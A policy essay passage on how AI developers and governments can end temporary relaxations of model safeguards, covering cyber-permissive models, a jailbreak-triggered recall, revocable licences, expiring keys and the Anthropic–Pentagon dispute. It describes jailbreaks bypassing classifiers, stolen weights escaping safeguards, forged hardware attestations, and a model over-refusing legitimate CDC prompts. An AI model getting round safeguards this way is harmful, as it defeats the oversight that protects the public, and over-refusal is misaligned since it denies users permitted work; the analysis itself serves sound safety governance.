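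Ending either kind of relaxation can be quick, since the developer can turn the safeguards back on or stop an account from reaching the permissive model. If the developer wants to restore only some of the safeguards, it can turn classifiers back on one at a time. But if the model was trained to refuse less, the developer has to retrain it or put new classifiers around it.

A permissive model also still exists after its last customer has lost access. Someone could steal it, or a manager could easily bring it back in the next emergency. Deleting the weights would prevent both, but a developer may be reluctant to destroy a model it expects to need. Anthropic's method leaves no second set of weights, but it isn't necessarily safer against theft. The classifiers are separate programs, so someone who stole Fable's weights would have something close to Mythos.

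Customers who lose access to a separately trained model may notice other changes in their work. GPT‑5.6‑Cyber did worse than GPT‑5.6 Sol on one of OpenAI's tests of finding and reporting flaws, apparently because it sometimes wrote shorter reports. A hospital that goes back to the general model might therefore get better reports as well as more refusals.

OpenAI can switch customers to a different model without their help. Their software can request the Red model by an alias, a fixed name that stands for whichever model OpenAI has assigned to it. OpenAI's *Daybreak Red* gives GPT‑5.6‑Cyber as the default. If OpenAI pointed the alias at a different model, whether more cautious or more dangerous, the software would start using it straight away.

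### How the access has grown

OpenAI began its programme in February 2026 with *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*. In May it added GPT‑5.5‑Cyber, which it had trained mainly to be more permissive and didn't intend to be much more capable than GPT‑5.5. GPT‑5.6‑Cyber, which followed in August, was also better at some attacks, but it stayed below the level that OpenAI calls Critical.

GPT‑6 Cyber, from November, is above that level. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that the model turned 948 known Linux flaws into working attacks, compared with 166 for GPT‑5.6 Sol in the same setup. OpenAI released it first to selected Red customers and plans to extend it to all Red customers. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* says the company added a different kind of safeguard by training the model to stay within the limits researchers set for it.

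So a customer who joined Red in August for one model may soon have access to a far more capable one. This is a different problem from a relaxation that outlasts its deadline. The same permission allows more with each new model, and nobody has to vote to renew it. A developer could address this by approving customers for a particular model and making them reapply for the next.

The group of users has grown as well. OpenAI's earlier help page barred customers from passing access on to their own clients. In August, OpenAI began letting companies such as IBM and CrowdStrike build the models into their security products, Axios reported.

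Anthropic gave its first Mythos model to a limited group in April and announced in August that vetted defenders in general would later get access to such models. By October, an independent researcher with an ordinary paid subscription could apply. The current version, which Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) introduced in November, is available through the same programme. Wider access may be right because many hospitals and small firms need protection, but each new customer may object when the access ends and adds another account that an attacker could take over. VKTR reported that an unauthorised group had reached Anthropic's most dangerous model within days of a launch, so even a short list of approved users doesn't guarantee that everyone else stays out.

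### The June 2026 recall

In June 2026 Anthropic had to use its control over the servers against its own wishes.

The Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Its letter reached Anthropic at 5:21pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, three days after the launch, and took effect immediately. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

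Techzine, citing Bloomberg, reported that several organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's scheme for selected defenders, could still use Mythos Preview, the restricted model from April, as a substitute. Anthropic had described Mythos 5 as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger, so these organisations lost fairly little.

The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a prompting method that bypasses a model's safeguards. The evidence came from the Amazon researchers' report. Anthropic reviewed it with Amazon and the government over the next two weeks.

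According to Anthropic, weaker models could match the reported findings, including OpenAI's GPT‑5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, which an order to Anthropic couldn't switch off. Stopping Fable 5 therefore did little to keep these findings from attackers, although it did keep them from using whatever else Fable 5 could do.

On 26 June the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and users worldwide regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

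Fable 5's new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but that figure is weak evidence of how well the model would resist a different technique. Anthropic did not quantify the extra false alarms in coding and debugging.

Even a small rise in false alarms can affect many people, because nearly all requests are harmless. Suppose users send a million coding requests, and 100 of them use the technique. A classifier that catches 99% of those will stop 99. If it also flags an extra 1% of the harmless requests, it interrupts about 10,000 more of them, or roughly 100 for every real attempt. These numbers are invented, and the true ratio could be much better or worse.

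When the new classifier interrupts a request, Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, responds instead. Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards and may refuse, but it was one of the models that could identify the flaws in the Amazon report. If it answers, the classifier has only moved the request from one model that can answer it to another. The main benefit is probably that fewer people can use the technique as a starting point for reaching Fable 5's stronger abilities.

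### Why everyone lost access

The suspension and the restoration were both fast. Anthropic received the letter on a Friday evening and announced the same day that it was removing a model it had released to hundreds of millions of people. Nobody could have withdrawn published weights even in a year. Fable 5 returned the day after the government lifted the controls.

The order was also very imprecise. A developer can only sort users by facts it has recorded, and Anthropic knew which account had sent a request but not the nationality of the person typing. Its current checks for defenders collect more information, but an individual can prove their identity with a driving licence, which doesn't usually show nationality. A hospital's permission also covers staff whose documents Anthropic may never see. So a similar order today would probably still cut off many people the government didn't mean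 to reach.

Ending a relaxation for vetted users should be easier, because the developer has a record of every permission it has granted. Anthropic could withdraw all of them without changing the general public's service. Keeping the permissions only for hospitals still under attack would be harder, unless Anthropic could tell which those were. A developer that expects to face this choice on day ninety should therefore record more at the start. It could ask each hospital which flaw it is repairing and have it report weekly whether the repair is finished. Some hospitals would exaggerate, but the developer would have specific claims to check.

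### The less guarded version returned first

Between 26 June and 1 July, the only version of the new model that any customer could use was Mythos 5, which had its cyber safeguards lifted. Government officials apparently trusted a short list of US organisations to use the model without classifiers more than they trusted users worldwide to use it with them. This makes more sense if they cared mainly about who was using the model than if they worried that people could get round the safeguards on Fable 5.

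All the programmes for vetted defenders rest on the same reasoning, which is sound as long as the vetting works. But it also suggests that such a relaxation may be hard to end in a crisis. These officials were worried enough to shut out every foreign user of Fable 5, yet two weeks later, with the controls still in place, they made their first exception for the defenders' relaxed access. If a new wave of attacks arrived on day ninety, the same officials would probably want the hospitals to keep their relaxed access.

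### The government's case and Anthropic's

Since the letter gave no details, much of the best evidence for the government's position comes from Anthropic. The company thinks nobody can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. In its statement, it said it expected someone to eventually find a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. At launch, Anthropic had disclosed that the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. The model behind Fable 5's classifiers was also the one Anthropic considered the best in the world at hacking.

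Officials who learned of a gap in those classifiers three days after launch could reasonably worry that there were others. The flaws in the Amazon report may have been minor, but the report was also evidence about the classifiers. Users could recover from a pause of less than three weeks, while the victims of a serious attack on a hospital or a bank might not recover what they lost.

Anthropic answered part of this well by pointing out that every company's safeguards have narrow gaps, so a government that consistently recalled models for them would stop nearly all new releases. Outside testers had spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak in a bug bounty, which pays people to find weaknesses, and hadn't found one. According to Anthropic, government testers at CAISI later tried both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If the old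 ones already deserved that description, the recall is harder to justify. But CAISI's tests came after the order, and a government that waits for such tests may act too late if a gap turns out to be serious.

The two sides seem to disagree more about how a government should use this power than about whether it should have it. Anthropic's statement accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". At the end of June the company asked for strong regulation that applies equally to all leading developers. This would suit Anthropic, because its competitors would have to follow the same rules and officials would find it harder to suddenly halt its products, but the request is still reasonable. A law could let officials suspend a model immediately, require them to give reasons within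 a few days, and provide for a quick independent review.

Anthropic also began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. The proposed score depends on four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how much effort someone needs to turn it into a real attack
- how easily other people could find it

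By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would score low on the first two. Agreeing on a scale before a crisis would make it harder for a company to play down a gap or for an official to exaggerate one. But the companies that sell the models are writing this scale, and it measures only how badly a safeguard has failed. It wouldn't help decide when to end a relaxation, because vetted users of Mythos don't need a jailbreak.

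Shevlane expected critics to say that structured access gives developers too much power, and suggested that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access. In June a government did take charge, but it had not published rules that would have let users predict its decision. Shevlane also doubts that publishing weights is as democratic as people often assume, because everyone who downloads a model can use it freely but gains no say in how others use it. Fable 5's users could not use the model freely and had no say in how others used it.

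The recall also showed that someone other than the developer can decide how the controls on its servers are used, since Anthropic disagreed with the order but carried it out. This is useful when a company is reluctant to end a relaxation because it wants to please its customers, as a regulator can then force it to. But if the government wants the relaxation to continue, officials may look for a legal power to keep the access open, which is dangerous.

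### How a recall differs from ending a relaxation

Anthropic's withdrawal of whole models in June was much easier than ending a relaxation on day ninety would be. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were three days old, so few people depended on them. The order also left Anthropic no choice, so customers had no reason to ask its sales staff for another month. And some of the defenders with the most urgent work could still use Mythos Preview.

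After ninety days with the relaxed model, the hospital may have dropped its old procedures. If the developer ended access to that model, it would be acting on its own decision, against customers who had done nothing wrong and possibly against the wishes of a health minister. It could still cut them off in an evening, but it couldn't recover the code and transcripts they had saved.

In the worked example, r was the share of the loss that stopping avoids, and c was the chance that someone stops the relaxation in the bad case. With r = 0.8, a relaxation is worth roughly 14.6 if someone is certain to stop it in the bad case, and roughly 5.96 if the chance is 0.1. In June the government's order pushed c close to 1. The June recall is good evidence that a developer can stop further use of a hosted model, but almost no evidence about c when no one gives the order. A better test would be for Anthropic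 or OpenAI to close a whole tier, during a wave of attacks, to customers who had followed all the rules.

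## Licences that can be withdrawn

A developer that hosts a model can end a relaxation by refusing the customer's next request. But many permissions cover something the holder already has, such as a drug in a hospital's cupboard or a model on a customer's own machines. Even if the grantor has the right to withdraw such a permission, the drug or model will still work.

### The parts of a revocable licence

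A revocable licence is a permission that its grantor can withdraw, usually when the holder breaks a condition or circumstances change. Suppose the developer in the hospital case writes one for the relaxed model.

| Part | In the hospital's licence |
|---|---|
| Grantor | The developer |
| Permitted use | Finding and repairing the flaw on the hospital's own systems |
| Conditions | Only named staff may use the model, and nobody may copy it |
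| Reporting | A weekly list of repaired machines, and any misuse within a day |
| Trigger for withdrawal | A broken condition, a finished repair, or evidence that the relaxation helps attackers |
| Procedure | Written notice, with three days to reply |
| What physically stops | Depends on where the model runs |

Because the licence can also be withdrawn once the repair is finished, the developer can end the access of a hospital that has broken no rule. The developer also needs reports of misuse, because without them it has no reason to act.

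Even with identical wording, the effect of withdrawing a licence depends on how the customer gets access to the model. Suppose a developer withdraws a hospital's licence on day sixty. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the hospital's next request fails. If the hospital has an ordinary copy of the weights, it gets an email, but the model still answers the next request. If the copy is encrypted and needs a new key every Sunday, the hospital can keep using the model until Sunday.

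Withdrawing a licence can also work when the grantor has no way to switch off access. A car still starts after its owner loses their driving licence, but the police can stop the car and an insurer can refuse to pay for a crash. Withdrawal works when the holder still needs something from the grantor, or from other people who will respect the grantor's decision. A hospital would probably obey an email withdrawing its licence because it could be sued, but a ransomware gang with a leaked copy of the model would not.

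### How the FDA permits a drug in an emergency

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has long granted permissions of this kind. Normally, a company must provide substantial evidence that a drug works before selling it. In an emergency, the FDA can allow an unapproved drug, or a new use of an approved one, on weaker evidence. The rules are in *§ 360bbb–3* of the U.S. Code (2021).

The process starts when the government identifies an emergency or a serious threat of one, and the Health Secretary declares that it justifies emergency authorisations. The FDA can then authorise a particular product if it concludes that:

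- the disease is serious or life-threatening
- it is reasonable to believe, on all the available evidence, that the product may be effective
- the known and potential benefits outweigh the known and potential risks
- there is no adequate, approved and available alternative

For an unapproved drug, the FDA's conditions include telling patients about the risks and their right to refuse, and monitoring harmful effects, as far as the emergency allows.

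An authorisation has no fixed end date. It lasts until the Health Secretary ends the declaration or the FDA revokes the authorisation, which the FDA must review periodically. The FDA may revoke it if the emergency is over, the product no longer meets the criteria, or other circumstances make this appropriate to protect public health. It doesn't have to show that anybody broke a rule. For a temporary relaxation, this is much better than requiring misconduct by the holder, because the permission can end when the reason for it ends.

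The statute also lets patients who have already started on an unapproved product continue after a declaration ends, if their doctor finds it necessary. Before ending a declaration, the Health Secretary must give manufacturers enough notice to take back unapproved products if they want them.

### The hydroxychloroquine authorisation

On 28 March 2020, the FDA authorised two malaria drugs, hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine, for some patients in hospital with Covid-19 who couldn't join a clinical trial. The authorisation covered drugs from the Strategic National Stockpile, the federal reserve of medical supplies. The evidence was thin, and included laboratory studies, a brief report on 100 patients in China and a French study of 20. President Trump had already praised the drugs in public.

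The FDA warned on 24 April that the drugs could cause heart rhythm problems, and revoked the authorisation on 15 June, 79 days after issuing it. FDA (2020) gave several reasons. Its scientists had recalculated the doses and found them unlikely to have an antiviral effect, while much higher doses would be too toxic. A randomised trial of 150 patients had also found that one of the drugs didn't clear the virus any faster.

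The most persuasive evidence came from RECOVERY, a large British trial. Of the 1,542 patients given hydroxychloroquine, 25.7% died, compared with 23.5% of the 3,132 given usual care. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial ruled out any meaningful reduction in deaths. Its investigators announced this on 5 June, and the FDA acted ten days later.

The authorisation's own reporting system contributed very little. By 22 May the stockpile had sent out about 2.4 million treatment courses, and health workers were supposed to report what happened to each patient. By 26 May they had reported on 1,763 patients. Many courses were probably still on shelves, but the FDA didn't know how many had reached hospitals. Without a comparison group, even complete reports would have been hard to interpret.

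An AI developer could easily end up in the same position, with thousands of vetted customers who promised weekly reports but are too busy fighting attacks to write them. It would then need an equivalent of RECOVERY, such as an outside team that compares hospitals with and without the relaxed model.

The revocation is some evidence that an agency can withdraw an emergency permission while the emergency continues and a president favours the drug. BioCentury's *Asserting its independence, FDA revokes chloroquine authorizations* treated it as a sign of independence, though it also noted that the FDA had taken more than six weeks to act on its own safety concerns. But the FDA was under less pressure to keep the authorisation than it might seem, because the federal agency that had asked for it also asked for the revocation, and by June few hospital doctors still wanted the drug.

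### What happened to the pills and the prescriptions

*Repeated cross-sectional analysis of hydroxychloroquine deimplementation in the AHA COVID-19 CVD Registry* (Bradley, Emmons-Bell and colleagues, 2021) followed 13,957 Covid-19 patients at 85 US hospitals. *Hydroxychloroquine and Chloroquine Prescribing Patterns by Provider Specialty* (Bull-Otterson, Gray and colleagues, 2020) counted prescriptions for the two drugs at ordinary pharmacies, which the authorisation didn't cover.

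| Period in 2020 | Hospital patients given hydroxychloroquine | New pharmacy prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| March and April | 55.2% | 222,382, then 106,184 |
| May and June | 4.8% | 37,537, then 38,803 |
| July and August | 0.8% | not counted |

Most of the fall came before the revocation. Even if no hospital had used the drug after 15 June, the share before that date would have been only about 6%, assuming admissions were spread evenly over May and June. Pharmacy prescriptions were also close to normal by May and didn't fall in June. Doctors seem to have responded mainly to the trials and the safety warning.

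Bradley and colleagues call this unusually fast, since doctors often take years to give up a treatment that doesn't work. They suggest this may be partly because using the drug had not become an ingrained habit. This supports ending a relaxation early, before people have built their work around it.

The revocation stopped further shipments for Covid-19 from the stockpile. According to KVIA's *US stockpile stuck with 63 million doses of hydroxychloroquine*, the government had 63 million doses left and had distributed 31 million, so it still controlled about two-thirds of the supply. The distributed doses were harder to deal with. Roll Call's *What to do with all that hydroxychloroquine Trump touted?* (2020) reported that some states had begun donating theirs to patients with other illnesses or asking for refunds even before the revocation.

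Hydroxychloroquine also remained approved for malaria, lupus and rheumatoid arthritis, so companies could still sell it. The stockpile's chloroquine had no US approval for any use, so nobody could legally ship it once the authorisation ended.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

The most obvious difference is that pills run out. A state with a million leftover doses can't make more, so it can treat only a limited number of people. A hospital with one leftover copy of a model can use it indefinitely and copy it in an afternoon. Keeping two-thirds of the pills in a warehouse prevented a lot of use, but a developer would prevent almost none by keeping two-thirds of its copies of a model.

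Drugs also pass through doctors and pharmacists, who can lose their own licences and mostly follow the FDA's advice. Software often has no such intermediary.

I think the incentives matter even more, but they run the other way round from what one might expect from a drug regulator's experience.

A doctor gains nothing by prescribing a drug that doesn't help the patient, so good evidence that the drug didn't work was enough to end most of its use. A model with relaxed safeguards may work extremely well for a hospital while someone uses a stolen copy to attack strangers' systems. Evidence of that harm gives the hospital little reason of its own to stop using the model.

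### Licences for downloadable models

Many companies that publish model weights attach a licence to them. Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* has no end date, but Meta may terminate it if the user breaches any of its terms. The user must then delete the model and stop using it. Meta used the same clause for Llama 3.2.

This gives Meta no way to withdraw permission from a user who has followed the rules, even if the model turns out to be dangerous. When a user breaks the rules, Meta depends on that user to delete the model. It's also unsettled whether copyright protects weights. If it doesn't, Meta would have to rely mainly on contract law, which is weak against someone who got the files from a third party and never agreed to the licence.

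The Responsible AI Licenses are a family of licences that attach a list of forbidden uses to a model. The version released with the image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022 requires anyone who passes the model on to pass on the same restrictions. It also gives the licensor the right to restrict use remotely if someone violates the licence. But the same document grants an irrevocable copyright licence, and the licensor can't remotely restrict a copy of the weights on an offline computer.

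### Utah's temporary waivers

Governments can also grant revocable permissions by suspending a rule for one company. In 2024, Utah set up a programme that lets companies wanting to test an AI product ask the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy for a regulatory mitigation agreement. The agreement waives particular state rules while the office monitors the results. JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process* reports that early agreements covered a mental health app for teenagers and a tool for diagnosing dental conditions.

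In January 2026 Utah made an agreement with Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets much tougher terms than Meta's. Doctronic must report every month how many requests its AI accepted and denied, how often doctors agreed with it, and any complaints or harm. Either side can end the agreement at any time for any reason, and Doctronic loses its legal protection as soon as it receives notice.

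Under Utah Code's *Program extension*, an agreement lasts at most 12 months, and a company can get one extension of up to 12 more. The company must request the extension at least 30 days before the agreement ends, so Doctronic's deadline is in early December 2026.

| Permission | Length | Renewal | Who can withdraw it, and why |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA emergency authorisation | No fixed end | Not needed | The FDA, if the criteria no longer hold or public health requires it |
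| Llama 4 licence | No fixed end | Not needed | Meta, for a breach |
| Utah agreement | Up to 12 months | One extension of 12 months | The state, for any reason |

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter objecting to the Doctronic pilot and recommending its immediate suspension. State officials refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) pointed out that the pilot was still in its first phase, in which a doctor approves every renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. It also told the members that such letters should come out of public meetings.

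The refusal was reasonable because the doctors' checks meant that patients had lost little protection so far. A request to suspend the pilot in its third phase, when doctors would check only a random sample, would be a much better test of the right to withdraw. The episode does show that the breadth of such a right can be a poor guide to its use. The board has the medical expertise but only an advisory role, and the decision belongs to an office whose job is to run such trials. *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the board still wanted the pilot stopped in July.

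The agreement includes no mechanism for switching off Doctronic's software. If the company carried on after a withdrawal, the state would have to pursue it under the ordinary rules. That is probably enough, because Doctronic has to be registered in Utah and pharmacies could refuse its prescriptions. Renewals already issued would also have a limited lasting effect, because each covers at most 90 days.

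By October the state had added three more pilots. One, which ends on 5 October 2027, lets an AI issue first prescriptions for acne treatments. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) quotes the law professor Sara Gerke, who notes that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones.

The proposed SANDBOX Act, which Senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025, would create two-year federal waivers that could be renewed up to four times, so a company could be exempt from a rule for ten years. With the renewal chances used earlier for sunset clauses, 41% of waivers would run the full ten years in ordinary times and 89% in a lasting crisis. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

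### Keys that expire

A developer that wants to lend out a model without relying on the borrower's honesty can try to build the licence into the technology. One method uses encrypted weights and protected hardware, meaning a part of a chip that even the machine's owner can't normally look inside. For the hospital, it would work like this:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and sends them to the hospital.
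2. The hospital's machine starts an approved program inside the protected hardware.
3. The chip produces a signed report that identifies the chip and the program. Engineers call this attestation.
4. The developer's key server checks the report and the hospital's licence, then sends a key that only the protected program can read.
5. The program decrypts the weights inside the protected hardware and answers the hospital's requests.
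6. Before the key's end date, the program asks for a new one. If none arrives, it erases the old key and the decrypted weights.

The hospital is then left with an encrypted file that it can't use.

The key expires only if the program checks the date and erases the key, so the arrangement depends on the hospital being unable to alter the program or copy the weights while they are decrypted. The program also needs a clock that the hospital can't turn back, unless it counts requests instead of checking the date.

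An expiring key, like a sunset clause, ends the relaxation by default. The chance of stopping in the bad case (c in the worked example) becomes the chance that nobody issues another key. That chance may still be low in a crisis, because the officials who would have opposed a withdrawal can ask for a renewal.

### Chips that need permission to run

Another idea is to license the chip instead of the model. The chip would run at full speed only while it had a valid licence, which is a short, digitally signed message whose signature the chip can check. Each licence would allow one particular chip to do a certain amount of computing. The chip would count down as it worked, then slow down or stop at zero until its owner supplied a new licence. Someone could deliver the licence on a memory stick, so the chip wouldn't need an internet connection.

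This would work on any model, including an open one whose safeguards someone has removed. But it could also disable unrelated software. A hospital that lost its licence because of a cyber defence model might lose the software that reads its X-rays, if both ran on the same chip. And it wouldn't cover chips that companies already own, unless the manufacturer could add the feature through an update that owners had to install.

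### What exists and how it can fail

Parts of this are already sold commercially. Nvidia sells AI chips with protected hardware and attestation, and cloud companies rent them out, mostly to customers who want to hide their data from the cloud company. A developer can use the same features to hide model weights from whoever runs the machine. Intel has also licensed chip functions, selling server processors with extra features that customers could pay to activate later.

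AI chips that stop working without periodic authorisation are still a proposal. In 2025 James Petrie, Onni Aarne and colleagues described a more flexible version, in which a secure processor next to the AI chip would check compliance with agreed rules and a tamper-resistant case would protect both. Such a design would need years of engineering and testing before anyone could rely on it against a determined government.

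The main weakness is physical access. Chip makers designed protected hardware largely to keep out other software and remote attackers, but a borrower who wants to keep a model has the machine in its own building. In October 2025 academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, in which they read the traffic between a processor and its memory with equipment costing less than $1,000. They extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD systems and used them to forge attestations, including for Nvidia's protected hardware. A key server that accepted a forged attestation would send its key to an unprotected machine.

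A hospital is unlikely to try this, but an intelligence agency might. The technology is therefore most reliable with borrowers who would probably have obeyed a written notice anyway. It still helps with them, because it makes stopping the default, even for copies they have forgotten.

Attackers could also target the key server. Someone who stole the developer's signing key could issue licences to anyone, and someone who disabled the server could cut off every hospital at once. Nvidia argued in August 2025 that kill switches in chips would be a gift to hackers. Nvidia has a commercial interest in selling chips without them, but the risk is real. It grows with the number of customers who depend on one server.

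### Whether a customer in an emergency would accept it

A hospital under attack has good reasons to refuse a model that can stop working. Its internet connection may be down, leaving it unable to fetch a new key when it needs the model most. It also has to trust that the developer won't cut it off over an unpaid bill or because of a government order, as happened to Anthropic's customers in June 2026. If an open model is nearly as good, the hospital can use that instead.

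Customers do accept hosted models, which can become unavailable at any moment, but often because they can't get an equally good model any other way. That gives a developer some bargaining power while its model is well ahead of open models, and less as they catch up.

A developer can make the key last longer. If a key is valid for T days and the hospital renews it every R days, the key will have between T − R and T days left when renewals stop.

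| Key valid for | Renewed every | Time left when renewals stop |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 1 day | 6 to 7 days |
| 30 days | 7 days | 23 to 30 days |
| 90 days | 7 days | 83 to 90 days |

The same number measures both how long the hospital is protected against a broken connection and how long the developer may have to wait to end the relaxation. The developer could send a cancellation to shorten the wait, but a hospital that wanted to keep the model could block it by unplugging the cable. If the relaxation is planned to end on day ninety, the developer could issue a single key that lasts until then. A broken connection on day forty would do no harm, and the model would stop on time without anyone's help, but the developer would give up most of its ability to end the relaxation early.

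A restricted mode seems more promising. The program could hold one key for the model with its ordinary safeguards and another for the relaxed version. When the second key expired, the classifiers would come back on, but the hospital could still use the model to summarise logs and write routine code. The developer could also borrow the FDA's rule for patients who have already started treatment, and let staff finish repairs they had begun but not start new ones. Someone would have to define a repair in progress carefully, or staff could start many repairs just before the deadline to keep their access.

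The developer could also share control of renewals with a third party, such as a security agency or a non-profit organisation. Cryptographers can split a signing key so that, for instance, any two of three holders can issue a renewal. If each holder independently agreed with probability 0.9, a renewal would succeed 97% of the time, compared with 73% if all three had to agree. Sharing control would help protect the hospital from a developer acting alone and the public from a developer that wanted to please a large customer. In a crisis, though, the holders wouldn't be independent, because the same minister could put pressure on all of them.

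None of these replies will persuade a hospital that has never seen the system stop. The developer could run a drill in the first month by letting the relaxed key expire on a quiet day while its engineers stand by. The staff would find out which jobs fail and have two months to fix them before day ninety.

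## Models installed on military networks and the Anthropic dispute

Much like the defence ministry in the earlier example, the US military has used Anthropic's models on networks that the company can't reach. In 2026 the two sides went to court over who may limit what such a model does, and the case produced sworn evidence about how little a supplier can do once a model is installed.

### How Claude Gov differed from the commercial service

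US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through other companies' platforms. Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California described how Claude Gov differs from the commercial service in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on 27 August in one of Anthropic's two lawsuits.

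| Safeguard | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions | Anthropic tailors the models to government work, and they apparently refuse less |
| Monitoring | Software detects harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene | Software gives prompts a risk score but can't intervene, and Anthropic can't see the scores |
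| Usage policy | The full list of forbidden uses | A shorter list, which still forbids mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare |

The shorter list of limits let the Pentagon use Claude for offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce the two limits that remained, and it couldn't see what the Pentagon asked the model. If an analyst had used Claude Gov to sift through millions of Americans' messages, Anthropic would have found out only if somebody told it.

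Most of these facts come from sworn statements by Anthropic staff, who had an interest in showing that the company couldn't interfere. But the government had ample opportunity to contradict the statements and didn't. Its lawyers even relied on one of them to describe how the Pentagon tests models.

Training is the only safeguard that needs no connection to the supplier, because it is in the model's weights. But it can also cause unwanted refusals. In 2025, the commercial model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix this. On a closed network, the same fix would have needed a new model.

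### How a new version reaches a closed network

Anthropic can't patch an installed Claude model as a company might patch an ordinary program. It has to train a replacement, which then goes through several steps:

1. Anthropic gives the new model to the Pentagon or to one of its main contractors.
2. The Pentagon and the cloud company that will run the model test its security.
3. They give it prompts that resemble real work, and compare its answers with those of other models and of people.
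4. If the Pentagon approves it, the new model completely replaces the old one.

Anthropic answers questions and responds to feedback during the tests but doesn't run or supervise them. The model stays the same after installation, and Anthropic can't access, change or shut it down.

Suppose a supplier in this position wants to restore a safeguard that it relaxed six months ago. It can train a stricter version of the model and offer it to the Pentagon. The Pentagon's testers would probably notice that the new version refuses more, and the Pentagon could keep the old one. So the supplier can't restore the safeguard unless the customer who benefits from the relaxation agrees.

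The supplier could also withhold new versions until the customer agrees. This gives it some leverage, but the pressure builds slowly because the old model keeps working as well as before and only gradually becomes worse than what others have. Open models have recently been about four to seven months behind the best closed ones, so after roughly that long the military could download one as good as its old copy. It might not want to, since many of the best open models are Chinese, but it could also immediately buy a newer closed model from a rival supplier.

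Withholding updates also leaves the relaxed model in place, along with any flaws a newer version would have fixed. This tactic is useful mainly to a supplier that is well ahead of its rivals and is negotiating the next contract.

The cloud company that runs the servers, by contrast, could presumably stop the model. But it has its own contracts with the Pentagon and no obvious reason to risk them over another company's usage policy.

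### The demand for all lawful uses

Relations between the Pentagon and Anthropic were good until late 2025. The Pentagon had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Both of Anthropic's limits were in force at the time.

That autumn the two sides began discussing a new deployment on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and give the department and its contractors access to Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the same two. The new term would have permanently replaced the limits, so this wasn't a request for a temporary relaxation.

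Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave different reasons for each limit. He argued that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and Anthropic feared that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. On lethal autonomous warfare, he thought the models were not reliable enough, given the harm a mistake could cause. He also offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

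The negotiations included something close to a temporary relaxation. Emil Michael, the Under Secretary who led the talks for the Pentagon, said in a sworn statement that Anthropic had offered exceptions at a meeting on 4 December. According to him, the Pentagon would have had to call the company in real time for permission to cross one of the limits. Michael later described this as Anthropic demanding "an approval role in the operational decision chain".

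An officer would understandably dislike having to get an exception by telephone. That is a reasonable way to relax a limit on a research project, but a bad one when missiles are in the air. The two sides could have agreed in advance on a short list of emergencies in which the Pentagon could act first and report afterwards. But Anthropic would still have had to trust the reports, because it couldn't see how anyone used the model.

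On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include the words "any lawful use". When he met Amodei on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised them. He gave the company until 5pm on 27 February to accept the wording. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or possibly use the Defense Production Act, an emergency law on industrial production, to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

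These threats were hard to reconcile, because the Defense Production Act would have treated Claude as essential to national security, while the supply-chain label treated it as a danger. They made more sense as bargaining tactics, since each would have hurt Anthropic.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and similar agencies six months to phase it out. Just over an hour later Hegseth announced that he was having Anthropic labelled a supply-chain risk. He also barred every company that did business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic, including activity unrelated to defence.

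Michael then finished a four-page risk assessment on 2 March, the next working day, and Hegseth signed the formal decision on 3 March. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of a contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had used two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of each in a different court. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit ruled against the company less than a month after Judge Lin had ruled for it.

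| | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit majority, 25 September |
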